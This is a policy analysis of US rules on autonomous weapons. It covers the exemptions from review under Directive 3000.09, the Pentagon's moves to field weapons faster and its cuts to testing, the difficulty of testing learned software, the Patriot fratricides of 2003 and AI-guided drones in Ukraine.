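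The testing duties cover more weapons than the senior reviews do, including semi-autonomous weapons and those exempt from senior review, whichever purchasing route a programme takes. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour, check that the AI is robust, and confirm after later changes that critical safety features still work. The directive expressly requires developmental and operational testing of weapons that use AI, but leaves the detailed methods to other offices. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive does not cover specific testing protocols for AI, which is true only of those detailed methods.

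The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need", at the request of any of the four officials who conduct them. The directive does not define urgency or set an expiry date for a waiver. A waiver covers only the reviews, so the department must still test the weapon.

### An easier route for defence

The directive exempts four kinds of use from senior review. The last column of the table is an assessment of what each exemption could do for an attacker, and does not come from the directive.

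| Exempt use | Main conditions | Possible value to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons | An operator selects the targets, and the weapon has no autonomous mode | A missile can strike a chosen headquarters |
| Local defence of staffed bases and of crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft | An operator supervises, the targets are equipment, and the attack is urgent or large enough to overwhelm the defence | Guns can shield an armoured column as it advances |
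| Defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels | An operator supervises, and the targets are equipment | Drone boats can survive longer in enemy waters |
| Non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as a beam that disables electronics | The targets are equipment | A beam can disable a radar before an air raid |

The second and third exemptions treat defence more leniently than attack. A gun that guards an airfield against drones can enter service without the two rounds of senior approval required for a loitering munition that searches for enemy radars on its own. If approval takes months, the exemptions let defensive weapons enter service months sooner, which would push the balance towards defence. However, the directive sets no deadline for the reviews, so its text does not show how much time the exemptions save.

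The directive's leniency towards defence is also limited. A sentry gun that selects intruders on foot as targets needs both reviews, even if it never leaves the base, because the exemption covers only weapons that target equipment. Read literally, the exemption for fixed sites also excludes a gun protecting an unstaffed radar station, because the site must have personnel. Many purely offensive weapons, by contrast, need no senior review because a human selects their targets. Whether a weapon is for attack or defence therefore matters only if it selects its own targets.

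If engineers copied the recognition software from the airfield gun into a loitering munition that hunts enemy vehicles across the border, the munition would need both reviews because its mission and targets are new. Commanders also need specific approval to use or modify an exempt weapon for anything outside the exemptions. Whether a weapon is exempt therefore depends on its purpose rather than its code, which is sensible because the same code can serve exempt and non-exempt purposes.

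But suppose the army bolts the gun to an armoured vehicle and drives it across the border. The weapon is still exempt, because it fires only at incoming drones and a soldier still watches the screen. Yet the invasion now costs less, because the army loses fewer vehicles on the way. Glaser and Kaufmann's definition measures what an attacker must spend to take territory, so by that definition the exemption would favour attack in this case. The directive distinguishes defensive shots from offensive ones, but an attacking army needs plenty of defensive shots too. In October 1973, Egypt used anti-aircraft missiles in much this way to protect its army as it attacked across the Suez Canal.

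The exemption for bases includes "networked defense", in which the weapon stands somewhere other than the place it protects. Software that combines radar data and assigns interceptors to incoming drones could also assign missiles to the drones' launch sites. In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS, a Washington research institute, expect such software eventually to make decisions at every stage from detection to the choice and use of weapons, in both offence and defence. Letting the software choose and strike launch sites by itself would require a new review, but the change might be no more than a new permission in a menu, which a rival would have no way of seeing.

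The armed service that owns a weapon must submit it for review if the directive requires one, and can ask the working group for advice. This seems to let the service make the first judgement about whether a weapon needs review, and the service has an interest in a quick answer. The department's purchasing rules must require a written record of each decision that a weapon is exempt. In its *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023), Human Rights Watch asks for more clarity about which person or agency decides whether a weapon needs a review.

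Defence secretary Pete Hegseth has since made it even easier to approve defences against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo he signed on 28 September 2026. Under that first version, lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the necessary information, services may not repeat a safety review unless a material change creates new risk, and commanders should weigh the danger of delay alongside the danger of using the system. The department said that the memo did not alter existing rules on operational use. Vincent (2026) reported on 10 November, in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, that Hegseth had issued a corrected copy. Legal and safety reviews are among the main checks that remain for a gun already exempt from senior review, so the memo could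 bring defences into use considerably faster. Data from units in the field would be needed to establish whether it has done so and whether quicker reviews miss more faults.

### How many weapons have gone through review?

The public record contains very little about which weapons have been reviewed. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service wrote, as quoted by Human Rights Watch, that "no weapon system is known to have gone through the senior level review process". At a briefing for civil society groups in January 2023, an official said that he could not comment on individual systems. Nine months later, officials were still declining to discuss which weapons had been or would be reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

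As of March 2026, senior officials had not publicly confirmed that the United States had developed lethal autonomous weapons or was developing them, according to the Congressional Research Service. Another of the service's papers, *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, adds that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier AI model (one of the most advanced general-purpose systems) inside an autonomous weapon. Congress has demanded annual reports on approvals, so some of its members may know more.

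An empty public record could mean that officials have reviewed several weapons in secret, or that every weapon so far has been semi-autonomous or exempt. In the second case, the senior reviews have not delayed or stopped any weapons. Without knowing which explanation is right, nobody outside the government can calculate how the directive has affected the balance between attack and defence; they can only infer its effect from the text.

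### The targeting doctrine and the presidential order

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, the official guidance on how US forces choose targets. Bloomberg revealed the changes in June. The doctrine describes current systems as "human in the loop" and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" (human on the loop). It also says that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

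The same document warns forces against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and holds commanders responsible whatever automated tools they use. It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions that involve AI, but does not supply them. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is compatible with the doctrine if the Pentagon was describing current practice and the doctrine describes the future. The doctrine is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released it, and the newest public edition dates from 2018.

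The doctrine keeps all of the directive's reviews, and the directive has always allowed humans to supervise weapons without approving each shot. Such supervision has long been normal for guns that shoot down missiles, but the doctrine now predicts it for targeting in general, including attack. According to the doctrine, AI will also shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it. That could worry a rival whose mobile missiles survive by moving before anyone can hit them, and Acton's account of crisis stability suggests that such a rival might plan to fire earlier. Nobody has observed this effect, which is inferred from theory.

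On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the general framework for AI in US national security. Agencies must adopt AI faster, remove unnecessary barriers to deployment, and adapt commercial and open-source technology. They must also ensure that AI is reliable and controllable by testing it rigorously and limiting what suppliers can do to it. Commanders remain accountable for its lawful use. A clause on autonomous weapons orders the defence secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year.

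The clause does not specify what the update should change. Officials could cite the policy on adoption to argue for fewer reviews, or the policy on assurance to argue for stricter tests. The yearly review is a clearer change, since more than ten years passed between the first version and the 2023 revision. Reviewing the rule every year gives it a better chance of keeping up with software, but it also gives rivals less to rely on, because a reassuring limit may be removed within a year.

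The deadline was 3 September. Searches on 4 December 2026 found neither an updated directive nor any report that the department had issued one. The department may have missed the deadline, or it may have revised the directive without telling the public, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

### The arguments over the update

Supporters of faster approval argue that the United States needs to keep pace with its adversaries. Most drones become useless when an enemy jams the radio link to their operator. Bondar and Mande argue in the CSIS paper that drones therefore need onboard autonomy, and that the United States cannot match Russia's rate of learning "by deliberating". The US government has also made a humanitarian case for autonomy, arguing in a March 2018 paper cited by the Congressional Research Service that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with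 less risk to civilians.

The argument from speed is strongest for weapons that intercept missiles and drones, but these are already largely exempt. For attack, jamming is a better reason, because an operator cannot give permission to a drone that has lost its link. Yet the directive allows such a drone if senior officials approve it. The argument also relies on unclear evidence about Russia. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has yet fielded true autonomy from start to finish on a drone, with Russia the closest, but later write that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems". They mainly propose a common software layer to coordinate drones from any manufacturer, but they also urge the armed forces to start experimenting with autonomy now, in training and exercises. The directive's definition of fielding excludes tests, exercises and experiments, so the Pentagon could run such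 experiments without loosening the second review.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth warning that a rapid update could endanger American troops, allies and partners. He asked how the department would reduce the risks of any revision that sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. His concern for friendly forces is justified, since a weapon that misidentifies targets endangers whoever is nearest to it.

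Evidence from other military AI projects partly supports his warning. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), and the office that promotes the department's responsible-AI guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects are a small sample, and they included surveillance and decision tools as well as weapons. Still, the second senior review is supposed to verify monitoring, among other things, so a programme that doesn't need this review has one fewer check on whether its system will be monitored.

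Others would leave the procedure alone and update the definitions, as Tan (2026) proposes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul. They Need an Update*. Bondar and Mande want the term "autonomous weapon system" to cover the software that chooses targets and directs weapons, as well as the drone or missile that delivers the strike. A network that ran both air defence and strikes would then need approval as a weapon in its own right, which would close much of the gap that shared software opens.

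The change would also have a drawback for defence. If a substantial revision of the algorithms counted as a new weapon, a network might have to go back to the three officials just when it needed updating to counter altered enemy drones. The exemption for base defence could prevent this, but only if the department separated the network's defensive functions from the rest, and the military value of such software lies in joining them. CSIS claims that the new definition would cover any software agent whose actions can lead to a kill, but the proposed wording applies only to agents that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Under that wording, a system like Israel's Gospel would remain outside the directive as long as an analyst had to approve each target, even if the analyst spent only a few seconds on it.

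## Faster fielding and independent testing at the Pentagon

Even a weapon that Directive 3000.09 exempts from senior review needs testing before troops receive it. Since 2023 the Pentagon has tried several times to deliver drones and AI sooner. In 2025 Hegseth cut the authorised civilian staff of its independent test office from 126 to 30, which reduced the capacity to audit military AI. He could order most of these changes himself because internal policy governs much of how the Pentagon buys and tests weapons.

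### From Replicator to a drone command

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and boats within 18 to 24 months. She meant it to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. According to press reports, the programme had delivered hundreds by the August 2025 deadline. A group of senior officials under Hicks picked systems already in development and found money for them, so the decisions skipped several layers of the budget process that they would normally pass through. Replicator did not remove any tests or reviews.

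The shortfall does not show that testing was the obstacle. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that some of the chosen systems were unreliable and that others were too expensive or too slow to build in large numbers. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group grew out of Replicator, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Pentagon Consolidates Unmanned Systems Under New Portfolio Manager*. Puresource News, a small news site, reports that the White House requested $54.6 billion for the group in 2027, up from $225.9 million the year before, though nearly all the money would depend on a separate spending bill.

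In its AI strategy of January 2026, the department argues that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not behave quite as its users intend. It aims to give the armed forces new commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and it creates a board that can waive requirements that are not in statute. The board could, for example, waive an internal rule on how long a trial must last, but not a test that Congress has required by law.

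On 29 June 2026, Hegseth also moved authority to a single official through the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026). ("Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) The manager is in charge of small and medium aerial drones, most uncrewed boats, ground robots, swarming software and anti-drone weapons. The manager makes the "milestone" decisions that let a programme move from one stage to the next, sets safety certification standards, decides when a system is ready for mass production, and oversees operational tests. The manager can also halt the fielding of any system, as far as the law allows.

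There is a good case for combining these powers. An official who sees the test results and controls production can stop a faulty drone quickly, and common safety standards would spare manufacturers from repeating the same trial for each armed service. But the manager responsible for delivering the drones also supervises their tests, which weakens the independence that makes operational testing worthwhile. The manager must report test results to the deputy secretary every quarter, but has much control over what everyone else learns, with a leading role in dealing with Congress about these programmes and, once the power is delegated, in deciding what information about them is secret.

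The memo covers both offensive and defensive systems, so it does not favour defence as Directive 3000.09 does. A separate memo on counter-drone weapons does favour defence. Vincent reports that the corrected copy requires officials to record any delay or refusal of a request to use such weapons as a "risk of inaction", and to report it to a task force under the new manager. An official who refuses a request therefore has to answer to the organisation that promotes the weapons.

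On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which a four-star general or admiral will lead. He argued that the military's procedures cannot keep up with changes in warfare, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. A planning memo of 30 November, described in Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), sets 1 October 2027 as the date for an initial capability. It tasks the command with "winning the cost exchange", which is close to the cost ratio that Glaser and Kaufmann use to define the offence-defence balance. The new command needs authorisation from Congress, but the planners write that without legislation the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

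| Measure | Approval steps removed or moved | What stayed in place |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator (2023) | Senior officials chose systems and found money directly | Existing tests and reviews |
| AI strategy (January 2026) | A board can waive requirements that are not in statute | Tests required by law |
| Single manager (June 2026) | Milestone decisions, safety standards and supervision of operational tests pass to one official | Legal duties, and separate management of the largest programmes |
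| Autonomous Warfare Command (announced September 2026) | None so far; the plan seeks powers over purchasing like those of an armed service | Existing arrangements, until Congress acts or Hegseth delegates powers |

### The independent test office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983. In a letter to Hegseth, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) recalls the scandals that led to it, including M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and test failures of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. Testing can prevent waste on defensive weapons like the Sergeant York. The defence secretary cancelled the gun in 1985, after further trials, because it offered little improvement over those the army already had.

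The armed services run most trials with their own test teams. The office sets policy, oversees the testing of major programmes, and reports to the defence secretary and Congress on whether weapons work in realistic conditions. It cannot cancel a weapon, so its influence depends on whether decision-makers act on its reports.

In his May 2025 order, Hegseth claimed that the Pentagon's testing office did redundant work the law did not require, and that shrinking it would save more than $300 million a year. Counts of the staff before the cut differ. A defence official put the total at 94, including 82 civilians, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled. The order left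 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, and ended contractor support within a week.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined the consequences at the request of a Senate committee. Its report, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), concludes that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. The remaining staff took on more programmes, some in unfamiliar fields. Stopping the contractors' work cut off access to test data for about two months, and the loss of secure rooms made it harder to examine classified programmes.

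The number of authorised civilian posts had recovered to 45 by January 2026, but unevenly. In GAO's breakdown, the cyber team fell from ten posts to five and then returned to nine, while the land warfare team fell from 19 to four and regained only one. The office's list of programmes to oversee also shrank, from 265 in the 2024 financial year to 173 in 2025. That is about four programmes per civilian post, compared with two before the cut. Some of the removed programmes had finished their tests, merged or ended, so not every removal meant less auditing.

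The gap is widest in programmes that use the "middle tier of acquisition", a route that skips many usual purchasing steps so that weapons reach troops sooner. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 such programmes, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staff told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. GAO asks whether the law should explicitly require oversight of these programmes, as it does for the largest ones. The single manager's portfolio excludes the current large programmes, so the legal guarantee of independent testing is least clear for many of the drones now receiving priority.

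GAO's evidence is strong on staff numbers but weaker on the consequences of the cuts. It comes partly from interviews with people whose own office was cut. GAO also identifies a higher risk of undiscovered faults but does not name any weapon that reached troops with one. Warren's office complains that by May 2026 the Pentagon had supplied neither a justification for the reorganisation nor the analysis of its effects that Congress had demanded.

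The department has also taken the office's annual reports off its public website. An official said that adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). This is a real danger for future reports, since AI makes it easy to compare thousands of scattered remarks about, for example, a radar that performs badly in rain. But the department also withdrew old reports, which rivals have had years to copy. Withdrawing those does little to protect the information in them, and makes it harder for the public and most researchers to consult.

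### Other audits of military AI

Auditors outside the test office have also examined the Pentagon's AI, and more of their findings concern how the department manages AI than how well the weapons work. Besides surveying ten AI projects, GAO reviewed the department's test policies in December 2025. It found that the policies covering most weapons spending largely lacked practices such as involving testers early. The department fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. According to GAO, officials planned in March 2026 to revise the policies by the end of the year. According to Warren's letter, none of the recommendations had been addressed as of August.

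The department's inspector general, an internal watchdog with legal authority to demand records and interview staff, has investigated Maven, a programme begun in 2017 to bring machine learning into military intelligence. Investigators set out to judge how well the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had absorbed Maven and supplied it to the armed forces. The public summary of the Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven* lists one open recommendation, which is classified. On 29 June 2026, the day Hegseth created the single manager for drones, the inspector general announced the Department of War OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), to check whether officials had acted on earlier advice about AI.

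MeriTalk reports that a separate audit found missing security controls on the connections between Advana, the Pentagon's central data platform, and the systems that supply it. Advana collects data from 437 systems, so an error or intrusion at one of these connections could affect decisions far from its source.

GAO, like the inspector general, can recommend changes but not order them. In March 2026 the White House budget director reminded agencies that GAO's views are "not binding" (Noury, 2026, *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*).

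### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The best-documented failure of an automated defence involved Patriot, an American air-defence system, in 2003, before today's AI. Patriot's radar tracks aircraft and missiles, and its software classifies them by features such as speed, height and course. At the time, the software followed rules that engineers had written and did not learn from data.

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both men on board. The software had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, so the operators saw the symbol for one coming towards them. They sent an electronic query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically with a code, but got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

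The operators could not see the wider picture of friendly flights because much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. A British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, identified several causes. The Tornado's reply equipment had probably failed without the crew knowing, and the battery lacked one set of reply codes. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad because they covered types found worldwide rather than the threat from Iraq. Training had taught operators to react quickly and trust the system but had given them little practice at spotting false alarms. The board thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed if the operators had waited.

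A day later, an American F-16 pilot's instruments warned him that a radar had locked on to him. He fired at it and hit a Patriot radar, but nobody was hurt. On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the software mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile. According to John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the shootings for the US Army, a headquarters had told the battery to make its launchers ready, and the system fired because it was still in automatic mode.

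In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance in Iraq. It counted nine engagements with enemy ballistic missiles, and judged all of them successful, in a campaign in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot's designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, when automatic fire makes sense, but nearly everything in the sky over Iraq was friendly. If, hypothetically, the software mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would classify 99.99% of flights correctly but still report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones.

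The board also found that the electronic query system performed poorly, and that training exercises had shown this many times before the war without leading to a lasting fix. More testing alone would not have saved the three airmen, because nobody with authority over the system had acted on the results. The board recommended giving operators more control, which meant changing the software, displays and training. Commanders had already tightened firing procedures after the Tornado was lost, but not enough to save the F/A-18. The army later revised its training and the software that classifies targets.

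These Patriots protected an invading force, so the attacker lost aircraft and crews when its own defensive weapon failed. The F-16 incident suggests that the failure may also have made pilots warier of their own side's defences. A similar weapon would probably avoid senior review under Directive 3000.09 today, because an operator supervises it and it intercepts attacks that leave little time to respond. Testing and training would then be the main protection against the same mistake.

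### Why learned software is harder to test

Engineers could at least read Patriot's rules and see that they were too broad. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting millions or billions of numbers. It contains no such list of rules, so testers must infer what it will do mostly by trying it.

A military AI system's performance can change sharply with the conditions. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate parts of Europe. Engineers keep adjusting it until it does well there, which can make it worse in tropical terrain without anyone noticing. To avoid this, testers need to cover many combinations of conditions. A camera that must recognise five types of drone in four kinds of weather and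 three landscapes, with and without jamming, would have to be tested in 120 combinations. Thirty flights for each would add up to 3,600 flights.

Even that would leave rare failures undiscovered. If a system fails each trial with probability *p*, its chance of passing *n* independent trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below *p*, testers need roughly 3/*p* flawless trials, enough to bring this chance down to 0.05. Thirty flawless flights in fog therefore show only that the camera probably fails on less than 10% of such flights. To show that it mistakes fewer than one friendly aircraft in 10,000 for an enemy, testers would need about 30,000 flights without a mistake, which would take more than four years at 20 flights a day.

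Updates make the problem worse. Programmers who correct ordinary software can often trace which functions the change affects and retest those. But retraining a neural network can alter its response to almost any input, so a version that is better at recognising a new enemy drone may be worse at recognising an old one. Performance can also drift without an update when the enemy repaints its drones or flies them lower.

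Simulation helps because a computer can run thousands of engagements overnight. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* suggests that an AI system may need thousands of simulated sorties before anyone has statistical grounds to trust it. But a simulation includes only the problems its designers thought of. Simulating a Patriot battery with working radios and the right codes would not have shown how the real one would behave without them.

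### The cost of waiting and the cost of failure

Hegseth made the case for speed in November 2025, when he overhauled the purchasing system. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he told the National War College. The reasoning is that troops who wait for a perfect weapon face the enemy without any weapon, and Ukrainian units now change their drones' software within weeks. The Senate Appropriations Committee also complains, in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, that the department buys new technology too slowly and is slow to apply lessons from modern battlefields.

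This argument is convincing where the alternative to an imperfect weapon is no protection at all. An airfield is better off with an anti-drone gun that hits half its targets than with none, provided the gun doesn't also hit friendly aircraft. But when the department skips a trial, the faults that testers would have found remain in the weapon, and troops discover them in combat. Testing is also not the only cause of delay. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) argues that requiring mature technologies could help the department deliver weapons rapidly, because programmes that start with unproven parts tend to stall later.

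An untested defence could be particularly dangerous between nuclear powers. Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, would include interceptors in space. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that campaigns against wasteful spending, told Military Times that he expects these interceptors to perform badly in realistic tests. A rival cannot safely assume he is right, so it may build more missiles in case the shield works. The United States could then provoke an arms race and still lack protection. If American leaders overestimated the shield, they might take risks in a crisis they would otherwise avoid. Independent tests would at least correct that overestimate, even if the results stayed secret.

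It is unknown whether faster fielding with fewer checks has so far helped attack or defence. The staff cuts and transfers of authority are on record, but nobody has published hit rates, repair times or failure rates for drones and anti-drone weapons from before and after these changes. Based on the earlier reasoning about reliability, the most likely effect is that weaker testing hurts defence more than attack, while faster delivery helps whichever weapons the department speeds up.

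### Testing that keeps up with updates

Testing throughout development, rather than only at the end, is one way to reduce the conflict between speed and testing. In its December 2025 report, GAO favours early, repeated tests that use feedback from troops and "digital twins", which are detailed computer models of a weapon that engineers update with data from the real one. The Aerospace Corporation (2026) proposes permanent test environments and approved procedures for quickly recertifying modified systems. Similar components would share standards where safety permits, so that testers do not repeat work.

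For the airfield camera, this could mean running every new version overnight on all the drones, weather and friendly aircraft recorded during use of earlier versions. Versions that pass would go to one base first, where an operator would approve each shot and testers would compare the results with the old version's. Other bases would receive the update only after that comparison. This shortens the wait and keeps the check, but engineers who see the same recordings every three weeks may end up building software that does well on them and badly elsewhere. Independent testers would therefore have to keep some recordings hidden and add new ones. The method needs a permanent staff of specialists, which an office that has lost most of its posts would struggle to provide.

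The Pentagon could also change how it measures readiness. Its usual scale runs from level 1, where scientists have observed a basic principle, to level 9, where a system has succeeded in operations. *Rethinking Technological Readiness* would add five conditions: the AI behaves as commanders intend, test evidence justifies confidence in it, its programme has sound governance, its training data suit the mission, and its operators understand its limits. Patriot had already fought in the 1991 Gulf War, so by 2003 it would have ranked at the top of the old scale. But it might well have failed the new condition on operators, given what the British inquiry found about their training. Applying the conditions would still require judgement, because no test can settle how much confidence is enough for a particular weapon.

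The Pentagon has tightened its rules in one area, AI-written code. An instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 treats such code as unverified, according to MeriTalk. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that are critical to safety or security, and AI-written code must pass reviews and security tests at least similar to those for code written by people. Developers remain responsible for faults in AI-written code.

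These rules would catch some dangerous errors, such as an AI coding tool removing a limit on where a gun may fire. They would do much less about a neural network that mistakes a helicopter for a drone, because that mistake lies in what the network has learned, not in a line of code that a reviewer could correct. The human check could also weaken if AI tools produce changes faster than reviewers can read them, the same automation bias that affects analysts approving targets. The instruction does require teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to write or test software. After an accident, an outside investigator with access to that record could work out which version was running and what its makers had tested.

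## Drones in Ukraine: rapid fielding in wartime

American supporters of faster fielding often point to Ukraine, where a unit can order a drone online and receive it in little more than a week. Russia and Ukraine have repeatedly changed their drones and tactics since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, so the war provides the main battlefield evidence on how the speed of fielding affects attack and defence. Much of this evidence comes from governments at war, and few published figures separate drones that use AI from those that don't.

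### From workshop to front

The Australian Army Research Centre reports that Ukraine had seven companies building about 5,000 drones a year in 2022, when the invasion began, and more than 500 building 4.5 million first-person-view (FPV) drones a year by 2025. The pilot of an FPV drone watches the video from its camera and usually crashes the drone, with its explosive, into the target. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank, puts Ukraine's output for 2025 closer to three million, and Russia's at about two million.

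Brave1, a government cluster that connects manufacturers with the armed forces, runs an online marketplace for military units. Since August 2025 units have been able to pay there with "ePoints", which they earn for verified hits on Russian targets. By 25 August they had ordered 22,000 drones and other items this way, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Military units have ordered drones worth over UAH 1 billion* (2025). Less than a year later the total exceeded 500,000 drones, ordered by more than 400 units, as the Ministry of Defence reports in *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*. Units can also order through DOT-Chain Defence, where the state purchasing agency handles contracts and payment. Orders there take an average of nine days to arrive, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Nearly half a million UAVs and other equipment delivered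 to the military*.

The nine days cover only the delivery of an existing product, not its development. Most of the money is also spent through a slower process. In the first half of 2026 the ministry signed drone contracts worth about $8 billion (more than UAH 333 billion), according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine contracted $8 billion in drones this year* (2026). DOT-Chain delivered goods worth UAH 31.4 billion in just under five months. Since March the General Staff has chosen what to buy centrally by combining units' requests with a ranking of drones based on combat data.

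The ranking probably speeds up updates more than quick delivery does. If Russian jammers change frequency and a drone stops hitting targets, it falls in the ranking, so its manufacturer has a strong reason to fix it quickly. The ministry also studies the most successful units to find practices to copy, according to Janes, a publisher of defence intelligence. Software can change even faster. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) describes how developers updated Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management system, within days while units were using it. The defence ministry could make most of these changes itself because they concerned how it buys and distributes equipment.

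### What the software does in flight

Most publicly described AI in Ukraine's FPV drones takes over at the end of a flight. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a drone made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. A pilot flies the drone towards a vehicle and selects it as the target. An onboard computer runs a neural network trained on combat footage to recognise vehicles and flying objects. Once the system has locked on to the target, the pilot lets go of the controls and the drone steers itself for the last 500 metres.

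Radio links often fail on this final approach, when trees or hills block the signal or a jammer near the target drowns it out. One remedy is AI, and another is a fibre-optic cable between the drone and its pilot, which radio jamming cannot affect but which limits the drone's range and can snag. Interceptor drones use similar AI guidance to chase Russian attack drones. An operator locks on to the target and the interceptor follows it by itself, which helps in bad weather and under jamming, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (2026).

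A person picks the target, so none of these drones is an autonomous weapon system. Under Directive 3000.09, they would be semi-autonomous. But a small change in how a unit uses such a drone could make it autonomous. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026) describes an operator guiding a drone to an area where, if contact is lost, it searches for and identifies a target on its own. It is not publicly known how often Ukrainian units use drones this way. The defence ministry maintains that a human always decides whether to use AI in a strike, according to LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026).

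The number of hits with AI guidance rose tenfold between January and September 2026, according to Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* (2026). Without the starting number, readers can't tell whether the share of all hits that used AI guidance rose, for example, from 0.1% to 1% or from 5% to 50%.

Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs the drone company The Fourth Law, told NPR that Ukraine would lose if Russia used AI to make decisions in attack and Ukraine refused to use it in defence, because people take minutes or hours to do what software does in microseconds. His argument resembles Payne's warning about one-sided restraint. But when his company's drone is used against vehicles, a pilot chooses the target, and the drone still gains most of the protection against jamming.

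### Attack and defence at the front

Drones have made crossing open ground very dangerous. The Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine’s Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026) describes a "kill zone" that reaches 15 to 25 kilometres from the front line, where drones threaten any person or vehicle. Neither army can gather the troops and armour for a breakthrough within 30 kilometres of the front without the other side noticing. Since 2025 Russia has mainly attacked with groups of one to three soldiers who try to slip between Ukrainian positions on foot.

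These attacks gain little ground for the casualties the attackers suffer. Re: Russia, a website that publishes analysis of Russian affairs, estimates that Russia lost roughly 100 soldiers, killed or wounded, for each square kilometre it took in 2025. This measure is similar to Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio, although it counts people instead of money and includes losses from every kind of weapon. In 2026, Russia gained only about 120 square kilometres by the end of October, compared with about 4,850 in all of 2025, according to ISW figures in Hindustan Times' *Ten Months of War to Gain 46 Square Miles* (2026).

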